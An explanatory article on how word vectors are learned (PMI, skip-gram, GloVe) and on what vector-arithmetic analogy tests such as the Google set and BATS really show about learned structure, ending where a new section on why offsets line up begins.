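# Word-vector arithmetic and whether people can check what a model has learned

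## What a word vector is and how it is learned

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that represents a word in a computer program. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, often billions of words, by adjusting them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Programs that search documents, sort them or answer questions have used word vectors for years. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, still start by turning each piece of their input into a vector.

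People can also add and subtract word vectors. In the best-known example, king minus man plus woman gives a vector close to the one for queen. No one had told the program anything about royalty or gender, so the sum looked like a way to check what a model had learned from its text without going through its output case by case. It is harder to say whether people can check this, and how they would notice that they had misread the numbers. The same difficulty arises inside today's much larger language models.

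### One number per word, or many

The simplest code represents each word as a list of numbers with one position for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each list has 50,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in that word's position. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this kind of scheme a local representation. It is easy to read because every position has one known meaning, but it doesn't capture similarity between words. Cat is as far from dog as it is from Tuesday, so a program that learns something about cats has to learn it again for dogs.

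A distributed representation spreads each item over many numbers, and each number helps represent many items. Hinton and colleagues illustrated the benefit with an example about apes. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas overlaps with its pattern for chimpanzees, the same change in its connections also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the corrections weaken the link between onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, so the liking for onions becomes specific to chimpanzees. A local code, which gives each item its own unit, needs an additional mechanism to generalize and correct itself in this way.

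A distributed code is harder to interpret unless someone designs it so that each number has a known meaning. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives the example of work from 1957 by Charles Osgood and colleagues, who scored words for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. The word "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6, where the 2.5 measures pleasantness. The individual numbers in a learned word vector have no assigned meanings. The programmer decides only how many there will be, typically between 50 and 1,000. Training starts from random values and adjusts them so that the vectors together better predict which words appear near which.

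### Counting neighbours and comparing vectors

The program learns from co-occurrence, meaning that two words appear within a few words of each other. The idea that co-occurrence reveals meaning goes back to linguists of the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with ongchoi, a word most English readers don't know. A reader who sees it "sauteed with garlic" and served over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear near the same words.

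A program can do something similar by counting. These are some of the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, with neighbours along the top:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is already a vector. To compare two of them, multiply the rows number by number and add up the results, which gives the dot product. The dot product favours words with large counts, so the usual measure divides it by the lengths of the two vectors. That is the cosine similarity:

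$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

Subtracting one word vector from another, such as man from woman, gives a vector called an offset. We can then check whether the offset from man to woman points in the same direction as the offset from king to queen.

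Raw counts have a defect, though. France appears near Paris and also near "the", but nearly every word appears near "the", so that count carries little information. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate that chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

If two words with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02 occurred independently, they would co-occur with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If they actually co-occur with probability 0.001, that is five times the chance rate, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. PMI is zero for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts and negative for a pair that co-occurs less often. For a pair that never co-occurs, PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. This is a problem because most pairs in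 a large vocabulary never co-occur, so a common fix is to replace every negative value with zero.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

The method that made word vectors popular is part of word2vec, a free software package from a team at Google. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that most people mean by "word2vec", skip-gram with negative sampling. Instead of building a table of counts, the program learns to estimate whether two words were neighbours in the text or were paired at random.

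Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the target (the word in focus) and one for when it is a neighbour. Both start out random. Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a" as an example. With apricot as the target and a window of two words on each side, the phrase gives four true pairs, including apricot with jam. For each true pair, the program also picks *k* noise words at random, such as Tolstoy and matrix, and pairs them with apricot.

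Next it scores each pair by taking the dot product of apricot's target vector *w* and the other word's neighbour vector *c*. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns the score into a probability that the pair is real. Jam's vector then moves a little towards apricot's, by the learning rate times 1 − σ(w·c), and the vectors for Tolstoy and matrix move away from it, by the learning rate times σ(w·c). Apricot's own vector shifts towards jam's and away from the other two. Early on, when scores are near zero, σ is about 0.5 and the corrections are large. Once apricot and jam reach a score of 3, σ is about 0.95 and training on that pair hardly moves their vectors.

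The program repeats this across the whole text. At the end it outputs the target vectors, and users either discard the neighbour vectors or add the two sets together. In symbols, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible, summed over all the true pairs:

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{n_i\sim P_n}\log\sigma(-w\cdot n_i)$$

The left-hand term grows when real neighbours score high. The sum grows when noise words *n*, drawn from a distribution *P<sub>n</sub>*, score low.

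Some engineering choices affect what the vectors contain. Mikolov and colleagues drew noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words slightly more weight. In a vocabulary of two words with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the rare word would be drawn with probability 0.03. They also discarded many occurrences of common words before training. Under their formula, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. This made training two to ten times faster and improved the vectors of rarer words.

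### GloVe

A group at Stanford went back to the table. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, count all co-occurrences once and then fit vectors to the counts. Their starting point is that ratios say more than raw probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, solid is 8.9 times as likely to appear near ice as near steam, and gas is only 0.085 times as likely. Water, which goes with both, has a ratio of 1.36, and fashion, which goes with neither, 0.96. So the ratio picks out the words that tell ice and steam apart. Pennington and colleagues wanted the offset between the vectors for ice and steam to carry these ratios, and that requirement leads to logarithms of counts. GloVe makes the following sum as small as possible:

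$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Here *X<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i*, *w* and *w̃* are target and neighbour vectors, and each *b* is a single number that accounts for how common its word is. The weight *f* reduces the influence of small counts, which are unreliable. It is 1 for pairs that occur at least 100 times, about 0.18 for pairs that occur ten times, and 0.03 for pairs that occur once. Pairs that never occur get a weight of zero, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The published vector for each word is the sum of its *w* and *w̃*.

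### What skip-gram turns out to compute

Skip-gram never calculates a PMI. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that under certain conditions it arrives at PMI anyway. The argument is short. Fix one word and one neighbour, and let *x* be their score. Each time the pair occurs in the text, training pushes *x* up with strength σ(−x). Each time the neighbour comes up as noise for that word, training pushes *x* down with strength σ(x). Write #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the counts of each word, and |D| for the total number of pairs. The pushes balance when

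$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e<sup>x</sup>, taking logarithms gives

$$w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

For the pair with a PMI of 1.61, the score is 1.61 with one noise word per true pair and zero with five. A score of zero means even odds, which is correct because at five noise words per true pair, noise produces this pairing as often as the text does.

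The values of PMI minus log *k* can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Skip-gram fits two much narrower tables, one of target vectors and one of neighbour vectors, so that their dot products reproduce the large table. Mathematicians call this factorising a matrix, and Levy and Goldberg call it implicit because the program never builds the large table.

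The proof assumes that noise words are drawn in proportion to their plain frequencies. Word2vec raises those frequencies to the 3/4 power, so the formula needs a matching change. A more serious condition is that the vectors must contain enough numbers for each pair's score to settle independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) write that this condition "is always violated in practice".

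Real word vectors are a compressed copy of the PMI table, and it matters which errors the compression makes. Skip-gram penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg compared skip-gram's vectors with the table itself, with negative cells set to zero. Their results suggest that a more accurate copy of the statistics is not always more useful. The table came within a ten-thousandth of a percent of the best possible value of skip-gram's objective, while skip-gram's vectors, with 1,000 numbers each, missed it by 6 to 7%. Yet the vectors got 63% of grammatical analogies right (such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest") and the table only 47%, though the table did slightly better on a mixed set of analogies.

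Karkada and colleagues learned more about what the compression keeps by solving a close approximation of word2vec exactly. In its simplest form, their version replaces PMI with the observed probability minus the chance probability, divided by the average of the two. The earlier example pair gets 1.33 instead of 1.61, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of minus infinity. Vectors with *d* numbers then capture the *d* strongest patterns in the table of these values and drop the rest.

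### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

Skip-gram's objective depends on the word vectors only through their dot products, which do not change when all the vectors rotate together. For example, two words with the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and they have a dot product of 24 and a cosine of 0.96. Rotating the plane clockwise by about 53 degrees changes the vectors to (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4). Their lengths, dot product and cosine stay the same, and the distance between the two points is still the square root of 2. But the second coordinate, which was large and positive for both words, is now zero for one and negative for the other.

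A rotation is a matrix *Q* with Q<sup>T</sup>Q = I, so for any vectors a and b, (Qa)·(Qb) = a<sup>T</sup>Q<sup>T</sup>Qb = a·b. Lengths, angles and distances all follow from dot products, so rotation preserves them too, and offsets rotate with the vectors. If the neighbour vectors are rotated by the same matrix, every score in training stays the same. The objective therefore has the same value in every orientation, and training from a different random start can end in a different one.

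Like rotation, stretching the word vectors leaves the training scores unchanged, as long as the neighbour vectors shrink to match, as Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. For example, two words at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every neighbour vector keeps all the training scores the same but raises that cosine to 0.6. Carrington and colleagues conclude that one set of vectors may score higher than another on a test partly because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. The problem is smaller when a model uses the same vectors for both roles, as in the version Karkada and colleagues solved, because then only rotations leave the scores unchanged.

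A reader can still interpret the vectors, but only by looking at relations between words or by choosing the axes deliberately. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes methods that rotate the space until its axes line up with recognisable concepts.

### Three separate questions

Three separate questions about a representation are easy to confuse: whether it has regular structure, whether a person interprets it correctly, and whether that interpretation improves the person's decisions.

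Someone might list the words with the highest values on coordinate 17, see cherry, pie and sugar, and name the coordinate "food". Even if the vectors have plenty of structure, that name may describe an accident of the random start. One way to test the name is to use it to predict which new words will score high. But a user who knows for certain that a model represents the topic of food still does not know whether its advice on storing cooked rice is right. Testing whether this knowledge helps requires comparing the decisions of people who have it with those of people who do not.

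## Answering an analogy by adding and subtracting vectors

The usual way to look for regular structure in word vectors is to answer analogy questions with them. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig introduced this test in 2013 in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. Each question gives three words and leaves out a fourth, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?" Researchers write the analogy as $a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to $b^*$, where $a$ is man, $a^*$ is woman, $b$ is king, and the missing word $b^*$ is queen.

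### The procedure

The program subtracts the vector for man from the vector for woman, which gives the offset $a^*-a$, and adds this offset to king. The result is a point in the space, and it almost never lands exactly on a word. So the program calculates the cosine similarity between this point and every word in the vocabulary. It then crosses man, woman and king off the list and returns the word with the highest cosine among the rest. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this method 3CosAdd. As a formula, the answer is

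$$\underset{x\in V\setminus\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x,\;b+a^*-a)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, the braces hold the three words that the program crosses off, and "arg max" means the word $x$ that makes the cosine largest.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tried the method on 8,000 grammar questions, such as "work is to worked as accept is to what?" Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The best vectors got 39.6% of the questions right, including 62% of those on verbs but only 24% of those on adjectives. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of which words occur in which documents, got at most 16.5% right. Random guessing would get almost nothing right, because the vocabulary had 82,000 words.

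### A worked example

Three numbers per word are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary contains these four words:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the query (4, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (4, 0, 0) | 0.894 |
| queen | (4, 0.6, 1.9) | 0.861 |
| woman | (1, 2, 3) | 0.478 |
| man | (1, 0, 3) | 0.283 |

Woman minus man is (0, 2, 0), and adding that to king gives the query, (4, 2, 0). The dot product of the query with queen is 4 × 4 + 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 1.9 = 17.2. Both vectors have a length of about 4.47, so their cosine is 0.861.

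King has a higher cosine with the resulting vector than queen does, so the program answers "queen" only because it excludes king. In a vocabulary of four words, queen is then the only candidate left. With a full vocabulary, queen would need a higher cosine than every other remaining word, but it would have a good chance because it is so close to king (their cosine is 0.895).

The answer, queen, counts as fully correct even though the two offsets in this example hardly match. The offset from man to woman is (0, 2, 0) and the offset from king to queen is (0, 0.6, 1.9), at an angle of about 72 degrees to the first. If the four words formed a parallelogram, queen would be at (4, 2, 0).

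### The Google test set and BATS

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built the larger test that became standard, which researchers call the Google test set. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined pairs from the same list into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500 questions. The set has 8,869 questions about meaning, covering five relations: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, cities in states, and male and female words. Another 10,675 questions cover nine grammatical relations, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer must match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counts as a mistake. Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 numbers each, trained on six billion words of news, scored 65.6%.

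Some examples illustrate the results better than the average does. Given the pair "copper is to Cu", the vectors produced Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but plutonium instead of U for uranium. Given "Japan is to sushi", they produced bratwurst for Germany and pizza for the USA.

The average also depends heavily on questions about geography. Questions about capitals make up 57% of the questions about meaning, while those about male and female words make up 6%. In Levy and Goldberg's results, accuracy with skip-gram vectors ranged from 15% on currencies to 91% on common capitals.

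Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, made a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations for each of four types:

- Inflectional relations connect forms of the same word, such as follow and followed.
- Derivational relations connect a word with another that contains it, such as able and unable.
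- Lexicographic relations are the kind that a thesaurus lists, such as the synonyms sofa and couch or the opposites up and down.
- Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, such as Athens and Greece.

Combining every pair with every other pair in its relation gives 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in all. BATS avoids some ambiguous words, such as "walks", which can be a verb or a noun. It also accepts more than one answer where several are right. For example, a dog is both a mammal and a canine. Even so, BATS is much harder than the Google set. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS.

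### Multiplying similarities and comparing directions

3CosAdd looks like a test of offsets, but Levy and Goldberg showed that it is also a way of adding up similarities between words. If every vector has length 1, the winning word is the one with the largest value of

$$\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,a^*)$$

The dot product of a word with a sum is the sum of its dot products with each term, and dividing by the length of the query affects every candidate equally. So the program looks for a word that is similar to king and woman but not very similar to man.

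In a sum, one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg gave the example "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" Their word vectors were rows of a PMI table with negative values set to zero. Iraq scored 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. Mosul, an Iraqi city, scored 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244, so it was chosen instead. Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since both are countries, but that difference is much smaller than Mosul's similarity to Baghdad. Skip-gram vectors produced the same mistake.

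Their remedy, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides the similarities:

$$\underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a)+\varepsilon}$$

Setting ε to 0.001 prevents division by zero. Iraq now scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236. Skip-gram vectors can have negative cosines, so Levy and Goldberg first rescaled the cosines to run from 0 to 1.

A different rule, PairDirection, compares the offsets themselves:

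$$\underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x-b,\;a^*-a)$$

It ignores how far the candidate is from king and considers only whether the step from king to the candidate points the same way as the step from man to woman. All three rules exclude the input words. Levy and Goldberg trained their vectors on Wikipedia and found these accuracies:

| Rule | Vectors | Grammar questions of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig | Google test set |
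|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | skip-gram | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| 3CosAdd | PMI table | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| 3CosMul | skip-gram | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 3CosMul | PMI table | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| PairDirection | skip-gram | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| PairDirection | PMI table | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Multiplying instead of adding nearly doubled the PMI table's score on grammar without changing the vectors. Accuracy therefore depends on both the vectors and the rule used to search them, so a low score may be due to the rule.

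PairDirection did very badly, although it is the rule closest to the idea of a parallelogram. Levy and Goldberg attribute this to the many words that lie in a roughly female direction from king but have nothing to do with royalty. PairDirection did better than 3CosAdd, by 45% to 38%, on SemEval, a test in which the program only has to rank word pairs supplied by people. The words in those pairs are already related, so the program mostly has to judge direction.

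The same wrong answers often recurred. Those that came up at least ten times for the same relation made up 39% of skip-gram's errors. On questions about cities and states, the skip-gram vectors wrongly returned "Fresno" 82 times. Levy and Goldberg describe Fresno as a prototypical location for these vectors, which suggests that the program had found only the right general kind of word.

### Letting the program return an input word

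The program would not need to exclude the input words if adding the offset to "king" gave a vector closest to "queen". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule and ran 3CosAdd on the Google set with skip-gram vectors. The word nearest to the query was $b$, the word the program had started from, in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, did the same with GloVe vectors of several sizes. Without the exclusion rule, accuracy on the Google set fell from 71.9% to 19.4% for vectors with 300 numbers per word, and from 46.2% to 30.4% for vectors with 50. The larger vectors were therefore more accurate than the smaller ones with the rule but less accurate without it. Papers that publish accuracies rarely mention the rule.

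The rule can also remove the right answer. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" The answer is "white", which the rule excludes because it is an input word. For the same reason, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can never return "doctor", which matters when people use analogies as evidence of social bias. The rule still allows words closely related to the input words. When Gladkova and colleagues tested "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", a typical answer was "potatoes".

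### Answering without the offset

Linzen then measured how many questions a program could answer while ignoring part of the analogy. The simplest baseline, Only-b, returns the nearest neighbour of $b$ without using the first pair. Ignore-a finds a word similar to both $a^*$ and $b$ but leaves out $a$, so it has no offset either. Add-opposite subtracts the offset from $b$ instead of adding it. All three exclude the input words as possible answers.

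On plurals, Only-b got 70% right. The nearest neighbour of a singular noun is usually its plural, so the program can find it without using "banana is to bananas". Add-opposite got 45%, even though it moved away from where the answer should have been. A high score on plurals is therefore poor evidence that the vectors have a direction for plurality. The baselines did badly on superlatives, however, so the offset contributed more to the correct answers there.

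Across all the relations, 3CosAdd averaged 60% with skip-gram vectors trained on a window of five words on each side, compared with 24% for Only-b and 31% for Ignore-a. With a window of two words, 3CosAdd averaged 53%, but the baselines dropped to 11% and 12%. The two-word vectors therefore gave stronger evidence of consistent offsets, despite 3CosAdd's lower score.

As another check, Linzen reversed the questions. If "boy is to girl" defines a direction, going from girl to boy uses the same direction with its sign changed, so accuracy should be about the same. Instead, it fell by 11 percentage points on average. For cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, which is partly unavoidable because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, where countries and capitals match one-to-one. 3CosAdd and Only-b generally lost the most accuracy on the same relations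 (the correlation was 0.72), as one would expect if both relied on the same nearby words.

Using GloVe vectors on BATS, Rogers and colleagues likewise found that 3CosAdd was less accurate when the missing word was further from $b$. Accuracy was 59% for inflectional relations, 26% for encyclopedic ones and 8% for derivational ones. They point out that men and women both sit, sleep and drink, so the words for them have similar neighbours in text, whereas "govern" and "government" are different parts of speech and occur in different contexts.

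Closeness cannot fully explain the results, because they vary even when the starting word and the correct answer stay the same. Rogers and colleagues kept "marry is to remarry" as the second pair and changed the first. "Apply is to reapply" gave the right answer, remarry. "Tell is to retell" gave betrothed, "acquire is to reacquire" gave fiancée, and "appear is to reappear" gave marries. The distance from marry to remarry is the same each time, so the offsets for adding "re-" must differ from verb to verb. The margins were often small. For example, betrothed had a cosine of 0.51 with the query, and remarry had 0.49.

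A word takes part in hundreds of relations, and its partners in them cannot all be its closest neighbours. Rogers and colleagues therefore conclude that a high score mostly means the people who wrote the test picked relations whose words happen to be close together in that set of vectors.

Schluter goes further and doubts there is any reason to expect analogies to work. Training places words with similar contexts near each other, so Dane and Frenchman end up in one group and Danish and French in another. Swapping the vectors for Dane and Frenchman would keep the average similarity within each group the same but break the analogy between people and languages. This proves that vectors can do well on tests of word similarity and still fail at analogies, but it is less convincing as an argument about training. Skip-gram fits a separate score for each word and neighbour, and Dane presumably occurs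 near Copenhagen more often than Frenchman does, so the swap would make the vectors fit the text less well. There are several theories of why offsets might line up, but one can measure whether they do.

### What makes up an analogy score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the standard test is flawed but object to concluding from this that the vectors have no regularities. To separate the two issues, they broke the score into parts.

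Write $o_a$ for the offset $a^*-a$ and $o_b$ for the offset $b^*-b$. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is the dot product of the query, $b+o_a$, with $b^*$. Since $b^*$ equals $b+o_b$, this expands to

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^*=b\cdot b^*+o_a\cdot o_b+o_a\cdot b$$

The first term on the right is the within-pair similarity, which measures how close king is to queen. The second is the offset similarity, which the test is meant to measure. The third does not involve the answer. In the worked example the terms are 16, 1.2 and 0, so 93% of queen's score comes from its similarity to king.

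Fournier and colleagues computed the same terms for all 40 relations in BATS, using Google's published word2vec vectors. Within-pair similarity was the largest term on average. Offset similarity was positive for every relation but almost always smaller.

The same algebra explains why the program keeps returning $b$. For vectors of length 1, queen beats king only if

$$o_a\cdot o_b>1-\cos(b,b^*)$$

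The right-hand side is the gap between king and queen, which the agreement between the offsets must exceed. If the two offsets are equally long, the squared length of $o_b$ is $2(1-\cos(b,b^*))$, so the cosine between the offsets must be more than one half, which means they must point within 60 degrees of each other. For inflectional relations, the type on which word2vec does best, the average cosine between offsets is 0.295, or about 73 degrees.

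Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding the offset from man to woman therefore moves the query a long way from king, but king is still the nearest word to it. This corrects the explanation offered by Rogers and colleagues and by Schluter, who suggested that the offset is so short that adding it hardly moves king.

### Testing whether the right pairs line up

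Even parallel offsets do not prove that the vectors encode a relation. If all the countries are in one part of the space and all the capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues call the average cosine between a relation's offsets its offset concentration, and warn that such clusters alone can make it high.

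Articles about word vectors often include a two-dimensional diagram in which the lines from countries to their capitals look parallel. These diagrams usually use principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which the chosen points vary most. As Schluter points out, if the points form two clusters, the diagram will show the gap between them. The lines across that gap can then look parallel even if they join countries to the wrong capitals.

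Fournier and colleagues used this kind of mismatch as a baseline. For each relation, they kept the first words in place and shuffled the second words so that no true pair remained. France might go with Beijing, for example, and China with Ottawa. They did this 50 times and compared the cosines between the true offsets with the cosines between the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two randomly chosen true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled offsets. It is 1 if the true offsets are always more parallel and 0.5 if shuffling makes no difference.

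These are the results for word2vec on BATS, averaged over the ten relations of each type:

| Type of relation | 3CosAdd accuracy | Accuracy with input words allowed | Offset concentration | Offset concentration after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.686 | 0.099 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
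| Lexicographic | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The regularity is real for inflectional relations. Two offsets from true word pairs are more parallel than two from shuffled pairs 85% of the time, although accuracy drops from 69% to 10% when the program is allowed to return an input word. The vectors have something like a shared direction for the past tense. It is too weak to get from a verb's vector to that of its past form, but much stronger than clusters alone would produce.

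Encyclopedic relations have more parallel offsets than derivational relations, but nearly all of that parallelism (0.170 out of 0.198) remains after shuffling. The vectors separate countries from capitals well but encode much less about which capital belongs to which country, at least as a direction. Encyclopedic relations rank above derivational ones on analogy scores but below them on pairing consistency.

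Accuracy on encyclopedic relations does not fall when the program is allowed to return input words. This may be because an input word is sometimes the right answer in relations such as things and their colours, as in the sugar example, so lifting the ban adds some correct answers as well as removing others.

Fournier and colleagues also built pairs from mismatched categories, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. Some of these meaningless sets had higher offset concentration than real relations, but the pairing consistency of the mismatched sets was always within about 0.001 of 0.5. When both words in every pair were random, offset concentration was zero, so parallel offsets require at least one coherent group of words.

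The choice of measure affects which vectors look best. Numberbatch is a set of word vectors built from text and ConceptNet, a database of facts and word relations. Its 3CosAdd accuracy on inflectional questions was 36%, about half of word2vec's. Yet it had the highest pairing consistency of the six sets for all four types of relation, including 0.924 for inflectional ones.

Pairing consistency measures whether true pairs are more parallel than false ones, but it gives little indication of how large the difference is or whether anyone could use it to find a missing word. Each average also covers ten relations, so the 0.559 for encyclopedic relations could combine one that is quite regular with several that are not.

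### Learning a relation from many pairs

The offset between a single pair of words is a noisy estimate of the relation between them. Queen is also the name of a rock band, so its vector differs from king's in ways unrelated to gender. Mikolov and colleagues found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs raised the accuracy of their best vectors by about 10 percentage points.

Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, took this further. They held out two of the 50 pairs in each BATS relation, learned the relation from the other 48, and tested it on those two. One of their methods, 3CosAvg, adds the average offset. Another, LRCos, does not use an offset. It trains a classifier to recognise the second words of the pairs (woman, sister, wife) and multiplies the classifier's probability for each candidate by the candidate's similarity to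 $b$. The question becomes which word is closest to king among words that belong with woman, sister and wife. With skip-gram vectors they found:

| Type of relation | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivational | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The increase from 11% to 46% on derivational relations means that the vectors contained much information that a single offset could not recover. A failed analogy is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a relation. Rogers and colleagues also found that LRCos performs just as well when it is allowed to return input words, presumably because "king" does not resemble a member of the class that contains "woman" and "wife".

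But LRCos succeeds by combining membership of a class with closeness to the starting word, and neither requires a shared direction from one word to the other. If Paris is the capital nearest to France, LRCos will find it even when the vectors from countries to their capitals point in different directions. That may also be why LRCos helps so little with lexicographic relations such as synonymy, since words that are synonyms of something don't form a class that a classifier can recognise, as words ending in "-ness" do.

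### Whether people's judgements fit the parallelogram

In 1973, long before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this arithmetic as a theory of how people complete analogies. They suggested that people find the fourth corner of a parallelogram in a mental space of concepts, and the idea worked well for a small set of animal names. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths tested it on a much wider range of words in *Parallelograms revisited*, using word2vec and GloVe vectors as the space.

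First they asked 486 people online to complete analogies in their own words, and collected about 30 answers to each question. Across three batches of questions, the most common answer came from 47 to 55% of respondents on average, so a test that accepted only that answer would mark about half of the responses wrong.

Peterson and colleagues then ranked the whole vocabulary for each question, once by the parallelogram rule and once by plain similarity to the third word, ignoring the first pair. When the two rankings placed a person's answer differently, plain similarity placed it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% of the time with GloVe. The parallelogram rule was slightly better at predicting the single most common answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in a hurry may simply write down an associated word, which would favour plain similarity in this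 experiment.

So in a second experiment they asked people directly how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. They kept the ratings of the 665 people who passed the attention checks. If the parallelogram theory is right, the ratings should go up with the cosine between the two offsets. They did for people and their tools, such as farmer and tractor or conductor and baton, but the cosine did not predict the ratings at all for synonyms or for opposites. The reason is clear for synonyms. Car and auto are related in the same way as buy and purchase because the words in each pair mean nearly the same thing, so both offsets should be short, and their directions do not matter.

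The last two experiments concern a problem that better word vectors alone might not solve. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's judgements can depend on the order. People rated the similarity 4.76 out of 7 on average when they saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", but 2.36 when the order was reversed. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the first pair shapes how people interpret the relationship. After "angry : smile", people would look for something that a person in that state would rather not do, and running fits exhaustion. After "exhausted : run", they would look for an activity that causes the state, and smiling does not cause anger. The researchers tested 500 comparisons in both orders and found significant differences in 75, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

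Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if one point is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first and third cannot be very far apart. People rated "nurse : patient" as a good match for "mother : baby", and "mother : baby" as a good match for "frog : tadpole", but they did not rate "nurse : patient" as a good match for "frog : tadpole". Nine of twelve such triples violated the inequality by a statistically significant margin. The researchers chose the triples expecting violations, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

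In both experiments, a word pair had more than one relation, and the pair it was compared with determined which one people noticed. For example, a mother cares for her baby and is also an older member of the same species. The offset between two fixed word vectors has a single value, so it cannot change with the comparison. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether the parallelogram would work better with vectors that change with context.

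## Why the differences between word vectors line up

Skip-gram and GloVe learn only from which words occur near each other, and they are not trained to solve analogies. Yet the offsets for some relations, especially grammatical ones, point in similar directions more often than they would by chance. Most explanations of this start from an assumption about the text.

### From ratios to a parallelogram

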